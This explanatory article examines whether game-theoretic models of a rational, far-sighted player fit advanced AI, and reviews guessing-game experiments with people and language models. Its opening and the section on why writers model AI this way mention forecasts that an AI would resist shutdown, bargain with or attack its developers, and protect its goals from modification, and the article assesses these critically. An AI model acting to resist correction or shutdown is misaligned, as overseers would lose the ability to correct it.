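# Rationality and strategic foresight in game-theoretic models of advanced AI

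## What it means to assume a rational, far-sighted player

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Much of economics is built on it, and people who write about advanced AI have since borrowed its standard player, an agent with fixed goals that plans far ahead and correctly foresees what everyone else will do. Those who forecast that an AI would resist shutdown, bargain with its developers or attack them often start by asking what such a player would do in the AI's place. How far to trust their forecasts depends on how much of this description fits the AI. The description combines several assumptions, and a reader can accept or reject each one separately.

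### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much the player values the result. Payoffs can represent any preferences, including those of someone who cares only about the welfare of strangers, so the theory does not assume selfishness.

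The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Ann and Bob each decide whether to cooperate or defect, neither seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A rational player picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p to her on average, and defecting is worth 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Defecting comes out ahead by exactly 1 whatever p is. So a rational Ann defects, a rational Bob does the same, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3. (This takes for granted that Ann treats Bob's choice as independent of hers. If she believes he will match whatever she does, cooperating can be the rational choice.)

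Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If Ann alone switched to cooperating, her payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain by defecting while the other cooperates. Nash equilibrium is the most widely used solution concept, which is a rule for predicting a game's outcomes.

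A player can be rational and still have false beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma this doesn't affect its choice, because defecting is best whatever it believes the other player will do, but the prisoner's dilemma is unusual in this respect. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet. Each can go to the station or the park, and each gets 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't. Both going to the station is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the park. If Ann wrongly expects Bob to go to the station, it is rational for her to go there, but she gets 0.

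### What common knowledge of rationality delivers

Could Ann work out what Bob will do from the fact that he is rational too? Sometimes she can get part of the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example, again with Ann's payoff first:

| | Bob: l | Bob: c | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: x | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: y | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: z | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

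Bob does worse with r than with l in every row, so no belief about Ann could make r his best reply, and a rational Bob never plays it. Ann's only reason to play z is the 4 she would get against r. If she knows that Bob is rational, she knows he won't play r, so she won't play z. Deleting r requires only that Bob is rational, but deleting z also requires that Ann is rational and knows that Bob is. In bigger games, the deletions can continue for many rounds, and each round requires another layer of knowledge about what the other player knows.

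Theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality. This means that every player is rational, everyone knows that every player is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Common knowledge of rationality may not settle what the players will do. In the example, the deletions leave Ann with x and y and Bob with l and c, so they still face the problem of meeting at the station or the park. Ann may play x expecting l while Bob plays c expecting y, and they get 1 each instead of 3. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently showed that common knowledge of rationality and of the payoffs rules out exactly those strategies removed by repeatedly deleting never-best replies. A never-best reply is a strategy that no belief consistent with the deletions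 so far can justify. They called the remaining strategies rationalizable. Every Nash equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, but often many other strategies are too.

Bernheim illustrated the gap between rationality and equilibrium play with a game in which players A and B have four strategies each. In the only equilibrium, both play their second. But A's first strategy is the best reply to B's third, B's third is the best reply to A's third, A's third is the best reply to B's first, and B's first is the best reply to A's first. These best replies form a cycle, so A can justify playing its first or third strategy with an endless, consistent series of beliefs about what B thinks A thinks. Whenever both players pick from this cycle, one of them has guessed wrong. But if each is equally likely to outguess the other, they average a payoff of 3.5, compared with 3 in the equilibrium. Bernheim concluded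 that rationality alone does not require players to play Nash, and that expecting them to do so is a psychological hypothesis about what people expect of each other.

### What it takes to reach a Nash equilibrium

Rationality alone does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, because players may not know what the others intend to do. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) starts from the almost trivial observation that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then each makes its best reply to the others' actual choices, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has to know that anybody else is rational. The paper even gives an example in which two players are in equilibrium, each certain of the other's move, while one gives even odds that the other is irrational.

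Aumann and Brandenburger's main results cover players who are unsure of each other's actions and hold a conjecture, a set of probabilities, about them. If each of two players knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium probabilities then describe the players' uncertainty about each other, rather than deliberate randomising as in the older reading. The players need not know that they both know these things. With three or more players, the result also assumes that the conjectures are common knowledge and that the players share a common prior, so that any differences in their probabilities come from differences in information. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little. However, Aumann and Brandenburger gave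 examples in which the result fails when one of the conditions is missing.

Older textbooks often tie Nash equilibrium to common knowledge, with some justification. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) restates a theorem from Aumann (1987) that for any Nash equilibrium, there is a model of the players' beliefs in which rationality is common knowledge, everyone starts from the same prior, and that prior treats the players' choices as independent. Without the shared prior, the same construction gives only rationalizable play. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore always compatible with equilibrium, but the agreement in beliefs narrows the possible outcomes.

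As an example of how a player might come to know another's mind, Aumann and Brandenburger tentatively offer a car buyer who has seen the dealer's statistics on how customers bargain and so knows what the dealer expects of her. Players can also reach equilibrium with hardly any reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, Nash imagined large populations whose members accumulate experience of which strategies work well. This process can settle at an equilibrium, though in some games, including variants of rock-paper-scissors, it cycles forever. Equilibrium play is therefore weak evidence of foresight, because a system may have arrived there by trial and error without representing anyone else's reasoning.

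### Looking ahead

Many of the situations that matter for AI unfold over time. The usual way to analyze them is backward induction, which means finding the best last move, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start. In a simple two-move game, for example, Ann has 2 coins. She can keep them, which ends the game with nothing for Bob, or pass them to Bob, in which case they become 6. Bob then either splits the 6 evenly or keeps them all. Backward induction starts with Bob's move. He prefers 6 to 3, so he would keep everything. Ann foresees this, compares 2 with 0, and keeps her coins, though both would have preferred the even split.

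Bob needs no foresight here. Ann needs to look past her own move, know Bob's payoffs, and be fairly sure that he will act on them. If she thinks Bob will split with probability q, passing is worth 3q to her, which is more than 2 when q is above two thirds. Ann can be rational whether or not she expects Bob to act decently. With more moves, the first player also needs a view of what the second player expects to happen at the third move. Theorists dispute whether common knowledge of rationality justifies reasoning all the way back from the last move, because the answer depends on what players conclude after an unexpected move.

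A player's planning horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account. Models use a separate quantity, the discount factor δ, to express how much the player cares about those steps. It is a number between 0 and 1, and a payoff's weight is multiplied by δ for each step into the future. A payoff now has weight 1, a payoff one step away has weight δ, a payoff two steps away has weight δ², and so on. For an endless stream of payoffs, the weights add up to 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), and this sum serves as a rough horizon. A discount factor of 0.9 gives about 10 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100.

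The figure is only a rule of thumb, since more than a third of the total weight still lies beyond the horizon in both cases. But two players with the same goal can behave very differently if their discount factors differ. Suppose each can have 1 now or 5 in twenty steps. At δ = 0.9, the later payoff is worth about 0.6 now, so the player takes the 1. At δ = 0.99, it is worth about 4.1, so the player waits.

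### Five assumptions in one

"Perfect foresight", as loosely used of an advanced AI, runs together five things:

1. Consistent goals. The player's preferences fit together well enough for a single scale of payoffs to represent them, and they stay put while the player acts. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no such scale.
2. A long planning horizon. The player takes many future steps into account, and its discount factor is high enough for them to affect what it does now.
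3. Correct prediction of others. What the player expects the others to do is what they do, or at least it has the right probabilities. Level-k models, in which each player reasons only a fixed number of steps about the others, drop this assumption and keep rationality.
4. Unlimited computation. The player finds its best action however much calculation that takes. Backward induction would settle chess in principle, but the tree of possible games is far too large for any computer to work through.
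5. Common knowledge of the first four. Each player has these properties, knows that the others have them, knows that they know it, and so on. This is a good deal stronger than common knowledge of rationality, which Bernheim's two players could have had while one of them guessed wrong.

An argument may need only one or two of these. Ann's defection in the prisoner's dilemma needs the first and almost nothing else.

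### Why writers model AI this way

AI researchers adopted the rational agent as their own ideal. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best expected outcome. But "rational" has never had one fixed meaning in AI. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the term's uses in the field, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no unified definition. The survey's abstract describes the general goal as making agents as rational as possible, but its introduction says this is seldom the goal.

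The survey takes four standards of rationality from Russell. Perfect rationality means maximising expected utility (payoff, in the terms used above) with every action. An agent with calculative rationality would eventually find the best choice, but perhaps too late to use it. Bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea, means settling for the first option that is good enough, and bounded optimality means doing as well as any agent could with the same computing resources. The last three standards relax the fourth assumption, unlimited computation. Even perfect rationality, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi define relative to the information available, doesn't require the third assumption, so an agent can meet the standard and still be badly mistaken about what its opponent will do.

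Writers on AI risk also argued that capable systems would tend towards the ideal whatever their designers intended. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, held that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour, and that almost all of them will protect those functions from modification and seek resources. The accompanying talk, reproduced in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), gives the example of a machine whose goals include playing both chess and checkers, and which therefore needs a way to weigh one against the other. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a much wider public to a similar argument, that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

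If the argument works, it supports the first assumption, consistent goals. Whether it works is disputed. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem behind it shows that inconsistent agents can be exploited, not that an AI will be driven to become consistent. The argument gives much less support to the third assumption. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, one can predict that a superintelligence would pursue these intermediate goals, but not the specific actions it would take. That may be enough for a general warning, but a game-theoretic forecast has to predict the actions.

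Economic theory offered a more hopeful reason to assume rationality. Critics had long complained that *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of the textbooks, resembles no actual person. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, suggested that machines might come closer to this ideal, and called such a machine *machina economicus*. Theories about how to design markets and other rules of interaction could then prove more relevant to artificial agents than they had been to people. Parkes and Wellman described this as a goal still being pursued. In an interview, Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, Parkes said that some problems are intractable, so no machine will solve them optimally, and that he expected perfect rationality to stay out of reach in many complex real-world settings. He was thinking of settings with other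 participants, where an AI that sets a price has to work out what the other AIs in the market are doing while they try to do the same.

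## The guessing game and players who reason only a few steps

Economists use a simple guessing game to study a problem that also arises when pricing software has to anticipate other pricing software. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Players guess at the same time and can't communicate. The arithmetic is easy, so nearly all the difficulty is in predicting the other players' guesses.

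Economists often call this the beauty contest game because in 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces and win by matching the average choice. A reader who wants to win therefore picks the faces that others will expect others to pick. In Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'*, the economist Richard Thaler still finds the comparison apt. But Keynes's contest doesn't multiply the average by two-thirds, and Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, points out that without a multiplier an experimenter can't tell how many steps a player has reasoned.

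### From 100 down to 0

Even if every player named 100, two-thirds of the average would be only 66.7. A rational player therefore has no reason to guess above 66.7, whatever the others are like. If she also believes that the others are rational, she expects nobody to go above 66.7, so two-thirds of the average is at most 44.4. Each further cut requires one more belief, on top of those before it:

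| Round | Highest guess left | Belief the cut requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | None about the others |
| 2 | 44.4 | The others are rational |
| 3 | 29.6 | The others believe that everyone is rational |
| 4 | 19.8 | The others believe that everyone believes that everyone is rational |

After n rounds the highest remaining guess is 100 · (2/3)ⁿ. This drops below 1 at the twelfth round but never reaches 0, so reaching 0 requires common knowledge of rationality, which involves an endless series of beliefs. Everyone guessing 0 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. If anyone guesses above 0, two-thirds of the average is below the highest guess, and whoever made that guess could have improved her chances by lowering it.

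The cuts rely on a slightly stronger rule than deleting guesses that are never a best reply. If everyone else guessed 100, a guess of 80 would win just as surely as 66.7, because the prize doesn't depend on the margin. A player who expected this could therefore justify guessing 80. But the argument assumes that players also drop any guess that, like 80 compared with 66.7, never does better than another guess and sometimes does worse.

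### What people guess

Nagel seated groups of 15 to 18 students in a classroom, too far apart to talk, and had each group play four rounds. The closest guess in each round won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time. After every round, Nagel wrote all the guesses and their average on the blackboard. Four of the groups, with 67 people, played with two-thirds as the multiplier. Their first-round guesses averaged 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and one in ten guessed above 67, even though two-thirds of the average can't be that high.

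The best first guess would have been about 25. A player who followed the argument to its end and guessed 0 would have lost to anyone who guessed between 1 and 40.

Guesses fell over repeated rounds, with the four groups' medians starting between 28 and 35 and ending between 3 and 10. Nagel measured each guess against the previous round's average and found that the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps. Players were reasoning from a lower starting point, but no more deeply. A much simpler rule matched 73 percent of the adjustments, under which players who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. A group whose players adjust this way can approach the equilibrium even if none of them reasons to it.

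The equilibrium guess also lost in three public contests that gave players more time than students, whose hurry may make them a poor test. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared the classroom results with contests run in 1997 by the Financial Times, the Spanish business daily Expansión and the German science monthly Spektrum der Wissenschaft. Readers had a week or two to think, and the Financial Times offered two business-class tickets to New York or Chicago. The roughly 7,900 entries had peaks near 33, near 22 and at the equilibrium. The average guess was 18.91 in the Financial Times, 25.47 in Expansión and 22.08 in Spektrum, and the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7.

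Many Spektrum readers explained their choice, and Nagel and colleagues sampled 50 who had worked out the whole argument down to 0. Twenty-one of them then chose a number from 0 to 1, and lost because they expected the other readers to reason as they had. The other 29 chose higher numbers to allow for less thorough readers, but most did not go high enough. The average for all 50 was 6.

Some readers did better by collecting data. Twenty-one reported trying the game on other people first, and half of them entered a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of entrants overall. One reader ran the contest online with 150 people and found that the winning number in that trial was 14.81. He or she then entered 14.2 in the actual contest and came within half a point of the number that won.

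### Players with mistaken beliefs

To explain these results, theorists need a model of players who respond sensibly to wrong expectations. In a level-k model, level-0 players choose naively, and players at each higher level best-respond to the level just below. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-k players guess 50 · (2/3)ᵏ, which is 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 1, 2 and 3.

Starting from 50 is a different procedure from cutting down from 100, and Nagel could tell them apart because three of the other groups played with four-thirds as the multiplier. No guess is dominated in that version, so the cutting argument cannot eliminate any. A level-1 player should still guess four-thirds of 50, or 66.7, and the median first guess was 66.

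Level-k players have an odd belief about the others, namely that all of them reason exactly one step less. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player face a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

A level-k player knows how common the lower levels are relative to each other, but overlooks everyone at her own level or above. Her estimate of the share at level h, for h below k, is therefore

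gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

Take τ = 1.5. Then 22.3 percent of players are at level 0 and 33.5 percent at level 1. A level-2 player considers only these two groups, so she rescales the shares to 40 and 60 percent. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-2 player in the level-k model would have said 22.2. The gap widens at higher levels:

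| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the last column, the guesses level off at about 22.3 as players take more steps. The whole population's average guess is about 33.5, and two-thirds of that is 22.3, so the deepest thinkers are right. In the level-k model, a very deep thinker guesses near 0 and loses. Camerer and colleagues preferred their version partly because players' beliefs in it get closer to the truth as they think harder.

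The cognitive hierarchy can also explain games in which people come close to equilibrium at the first attempt. Suppose many firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for a fraction d of them. A firm that enters earns 1 if there is room for all entrants and 0 if there isn't, while a firm that stays out earns 0.5. Level 0 enters half the time, and level 1 enters only if d is above 0.5. With τ = 1.5, level 2 expects 20 percent of firms to enter when d is below 0.5 and 80 percent when it is above. It therefore enters when d is between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.8, because it expects the lower levels to leave room. Total entry then rises roughly in line with d, as it does in experiments, even though most firms are wrong about what the others will do.

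### Players who make mistakes

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the correct beliefs and gave up the exact best replies. In a quantal response equilibrium, players know the probabilities of each other's actions but sometimes choose a worse action themselves, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual version is the logit rule, in which a player takes action j with probability

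P(j) = e^(λuⱼ) / Σₖ e^(λuₖ).

Here uⱼ is the expected payoff of action j, the sum runs over all the player's actions, and λ sets how closely choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma with Ann and Bob, defecting was worth 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player did. Under the logit rule, Ann therefore defects with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ)), which is 73 percent at λ = 1 and 95 percent at λ = 3. Most games are harder to solve because the difference in payoffs depends on what the other players do, and those players also make mistakes. Solving these games requires finding probabilities for all players at once, so that each player's probabilities follow the logit rule given everyone else's. In the guessing game, a few mistaken high guesses raise the target, so players who correctly expect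 them also guess above 0.

People seem to depart from the ideal in both ways. Experiments in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) found noisy choices that respond to payoffs and, in some games, players who underestimate the others. The paper also includes a proof that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a quantal response model in which players underestimate the others.

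### Objections to the models

Critics often complain that the modeller chooses level 0, which determines all the higher levels. Camerer and colleagues themselves call uniformly random play a placeholder. In the guessing game, 50 is a natural starting point, though the Financial Times printed an example in which 20 won, and Nagel and colleagues suspect that this example lowered the entries. In a negotiation or a price war, it is much less obvious what a naive player would do.

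The defence is that a bad choice of level 0 should show up in the data. Nagel used the same starting point of 50 with three different multipliers, and each time significantly more guesses fell near the predicted steps than between them. Nagel and colleagues later criticised this method for fixing the cluster centres in advance. They let the data determine the centres of the lower levels and still found levels 1, 2 and 3 in all their samples. This is good evidence for starting from 50 in the guessing game, but it doesn't show where to start in other games.

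A player's level also isn't a fixed trait. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data, and the estimates average about 1.6 but range from 0 to 4.9. They are about 1 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists, and higher stakes roughly doubled the estimate in one comparison. Camerer and colleagues argue that this variation makes sense if people think further when thinking is easier for them or pays better, but they left the theory of that trade-off between effort and reward to future work. Without such a theory, someone predicting how a new group will play has to guess τ, though about half of the 24 samples are compatible with a value of 1.5.

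Guesses also depend on who the opponents are. In 1981 a French magazine ran a version of the game for readers who had already solved a series of puzzles and knew the other contestants had too. They chose whole numbers up to a billion. According to the blog post *nagels guessingbeauty contest game* (2009), two-thirds of the average was 8.99 percent of the maximum, far below the usual first-round result. Wait But Why's *Can You Guess What Other Readers Are Guessing?* similarly suggests that its readers guessed lower than those of the New York Times because they think their fellow readers are smart.

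A guess of 22 might therefore come from someone who can reason only two steps, or from someone who can reason indefinitely but expects the others to stop early. The same ambiguity affects the guesses of language models. The two-player version separates these explanations. The lower of two guesses is always closer to two-thirds of their average, so a guess of 0 can't lose, whatever the player thinks of the opponent. Yet Camerer and colleagues report that students at Pasadena City College averaged 54 in this version, and expecting the opponent to stop early can't explain that. Students at the California Institute of Technology chose 0 more often than any other number but still averaged 22.

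The most technical objection is that the models can fit any behaviour after the fact. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that, without strong restrictions on players' errors, a quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of being played. Suppose action B is worth 2 more than action A, but players in an experiment choose A 90 percent of the time. The modeller can assume that players overrate A by 3 with probability 0.9 and underrate it by 27 otherwise. The errors average zero and the model predicts 90 percent for A, but this fit is no evidence that the model is right, because the modeller chose the errors to produce it.

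Haile and colleagues concluded that a good fit means little until the modeller restricts the errors, not that the idea is wrong. The logit rule restricts them, often severely in games with more than two actions. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed weaker conditions that still have testable consequences. One is that a better action must be more likely than a worse one, which excludes the example above. Another remedy is to keep the same error distribution across several related games and check whether behaviour changes as predicted.

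The cognitive hierarchy model is less flexible, because τ is its only adjustable parameter once level 0 is settled. Camerer and colleagues chose τ to match the average guess in each sample, so a good fit to the averages is expected. They did not fit τ to the spread of guesses, but the model's predicted spread still correlated at 0.72 with the actual spread. The model also fitted better than Nash equilibrium in all five sets of other games. It failed badly in three individual games, where many people chose the equilibrium action even though no number of thinking steps leads to it.

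### When players disagree about who is rational

In the cognitive hierarchy model, all players underestimate the others in the same way. Shi and Naumov (2024), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, drop this assumption and specify separately whom each player believes to be rational and what each believes about the others' beliefs. Their example is a guessing game in which two adults and a child each pick a whole number from 1 to 10, aiming for two-thirds of the average of the other two numbers.

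If all three players are rational, believe the others are rational, believe the others believe this, and so on, the highest reasonable guess falls from 10 to 7, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1. If the adults instead think the child might guess anything, the first round of reasoning still lowers each adult's limit to 7. In the second round, an adult expects at most 7 from the other adult and 10 from the child, so the target is at most 5.7 and she won't guess above 6. A third round lowers the limit to 5, where it stays because two-thirds of the average of 5 and 10 is 5. The adults are still rational and certain of each other's rationality, but no further reasoning lets them rule out any guess from 1 to 5.

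The adults reason this way whether or not they are right about the child. If she is rational and realises that the adults think she isn't, she can work out that neither of them will guess above 5, so she never guesses above 3. If she is rational but assumes that all three trust each other's reasoning, she guesses 1, while the adults may guess anything up to 5.

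## How many steps ahead language models reason

Economists and computer scientists now run the guessing game on large language models, partly because models cost less than student volunteers. Companies have also begun to let models negotiate and buy on people's behalf, so how models respond to other players matters in itself. A guess of 22 is even more ambiguous from a model than from a person, because decades of papers and textbooks discuss the game. A model trained on them can reproduce the equilibrium, or a typical human guess, without working out either.

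### Guessing lower than people

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) took 16 guessing-game experiments from five earlier studies and put a language model in one player's place. It collected 50 answers per experiment from each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, for a total of 4,000. The opponents existed only as a description in the prompt, such as "undergraduate students", and each answer was a single guess made without feedback. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so these models are now roughly one and a half to two and a half years old.

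In a game with 18 undergraduates and a multiplier of two-thirds, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 for Llama to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini, while Nagel's students had averaged 36.7. The models guessed lower when the prompt described cleverer opponents. Gemini averaged 24.9 against people who score badly on a test of cognitive reflection and 0.4 against people who score well, so the higher guess doesn't mark the limit of its reasoning.

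Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models play in a more sophisticated way than people, and that they tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than people do. But a good guess also lies below the human average, because the target is a fraction of that average. A fairer test is to compare each guess with the number that would have won if the model had joined 17 people with the recorded average:

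| Opponents and multiplier | People's average | Winning number (approx.) | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 0.7 |

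Llama guessed too low in all four games and Gemini in three, so these two models did overestimate people. This hurt Llama most in the first game, where anyone who guessed between 3 and 43 would have beaten it. The other three models don't fit this pattern. Claude guessed too low in the first game, too high against the conference audience, and close to the winning number in between. The two GPT models guessed between 19 and 27 in all four games and barely changed their guesses when the multiplier fell from two-thirds to a half, although this nearly halves the winning number, so their accuracy in the first game seems partly due to luck.

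The prompts may have made these results harder to interpret. They described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, which could lead it to imitate a student as well as try to beat one. They also did not mention a prize.

The two-player version is a cleaner test because a guess of 0 can't lose, whatever the opponent does. Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations in the 500 answers, and it found none that explained this. In one answer, GPT-4o mini reasons from 50 to 33 to 22 and then guesses 22, which is a suitable approach against many players but not against one. All five models also guessed lower against conference audiences than against students, although the opponent's identity shouldn't have mattered. People do badly too. In the original experiment, 10 percent of students and 37 percent of conference audiences chose 0.

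Small changes in wording can move a model by a whole level. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in the game with 18 undergraduates rose from 22.2 to 33.5, which is the difference between level 2 and level 1. When they recast the game as a television contest with stones, Llama averaged exactly 0 in 10 of the 16 experiments. Results also vary with model size. In a separate test of Llama models in the same undergraduate game, the average fell from 53.0 for a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 17.7 for one with 405 billion. Given this variation, it isn't surprising that *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found the opposite of the headline result. Its model agents reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below people, although their guesses moved towards the equilibrium when they played repeatedly.

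### Humans and AIs as opponents

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) varied only the opponents, asking for a guess against humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". In October 2025, Kim ran each of the three prompts 50 times on 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for a total of 4,200 trials. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were new at the time and are now more than a year old.

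Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Twelve of them guessed 0 against AIs, while others lowered their guesses but stayed above 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, typically guessed 20 against humans and 9 against other AIs. Most of the remaining seven models were older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 and Claude 3 Haiku 33, whoever the opponents were.

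Kim calls this self-awareness, in a purely behavioural sense, and concludes that the models rank themselves above other AIs and other AIs above humans. The evidence that they rank themselves highest is weak. For 13 of the 21 models, the median guess was the same against "other AI models" and against "AI models like you", and the average gap between the medians was only 1.15 points. A model could also guess lower at the mention of AI without representing itself, because it could have learned from its training text that people think of machines as logical.

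A guess of 20 falls between the best guess in Nagel's classroom and the winning numbers in the newspaper and magazine contests. These models therefore predicted people's guesses rather well, and a guess of 20 doesn't show that they underestimated people's reasoning.

They were less accurate about other models. If each of the 28 models entered its typical guess against "other AI models" in a single contest, the guesses would average 7.8 and the winning number would be 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with a guess of 5, and every model that guessed 0 would lose. The prompt didn't specify which AIs were playing, and 0 is a good guess against the twelve models that shifted most strongly to the equilibrium. Against a mixed field, models that guess 0 make the same mistake as the magazine readers who worked out the whole argument and expected everyone else to have done so.

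People make similar assumptions about models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), participants played guessing games in a laboratory against other participants and against language models, with a prize of £3 in the basic version. Participants guessed significantly lower against the models, mainly because strong reasoners chose 0 more often. These strong reasoners mentioned the models' reasoning ability and cooperativeness. In the basic version, which has three players, guessing 0 is fairly safe even if the models are less rational than expected. If both opponents guess the same number x, the target is 4x/9, which is closer to 0 than to x. In a larger group, guessing 0 can easily lose if the models are less rational than expected.

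According to *BehaviorBench* (2026), most earlier studies of economic games have language models play against other models, and few match them with people's recorded choices. *BehaviorBench* matches models with human choices in the guessing game, using records from MobLab, an online platform for economic games.

### Reasoning in games that models haven't read about

Any of these results could reflect memory rather than reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes two other studies from 2026 that give reason to suspect this. When Nie and colleagues replaced well-known games with ones that had randomly generated payoffs, the models' performance dropped sharply. When Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the equilibrium moved, models kept playing the strategy that had been right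 before.

Zhang and Sarkar also point out that many games can't measure depth even without this problem, because different depths lead to the same move. Suppose two players divide a pool of items, and each gets what it claims only if the claims are compatible. If a level 0 player claims some bundle, a level 1 player claims everything else. A level 2 player then claims what level 1 leaves, which is the original bundle, so its claim is the same as the level 0 player's.

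They therefore built four games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. One modifies a known money-request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of points from 50 to 70 and receive what they ask for. Asking for exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70. The best reply is 68, which earns 68 + 24 = 92 points, so a level-1 player asks for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

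In this game, deeper reasoning helps only up to one level above the opponent, and misjudging the opponent's level loses points. Suppose the opponent is at level 0 and asks for 70. A player who mistakes it for level 1 asks for 66 and gets 66, when a correct judgement would have earned 92. It would have done better to ask for 70 without considering the opponent. Each further level of overestimation loses another 2 points. A player can also lose points by underestimating the opponent. If the opponent asks for 66, a player who expects 68 also asks for 66 and gets no bonus, while the best reply of 64 would have earned 88.

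In the altered money-request game, a model could follow the pattern by subtracting 2 each time. The Ring 11–20 game prevents this shortcut. Five players sit in a circle, and each asks for up to 20 points. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. The moves for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 gives the wrong move at level 4.

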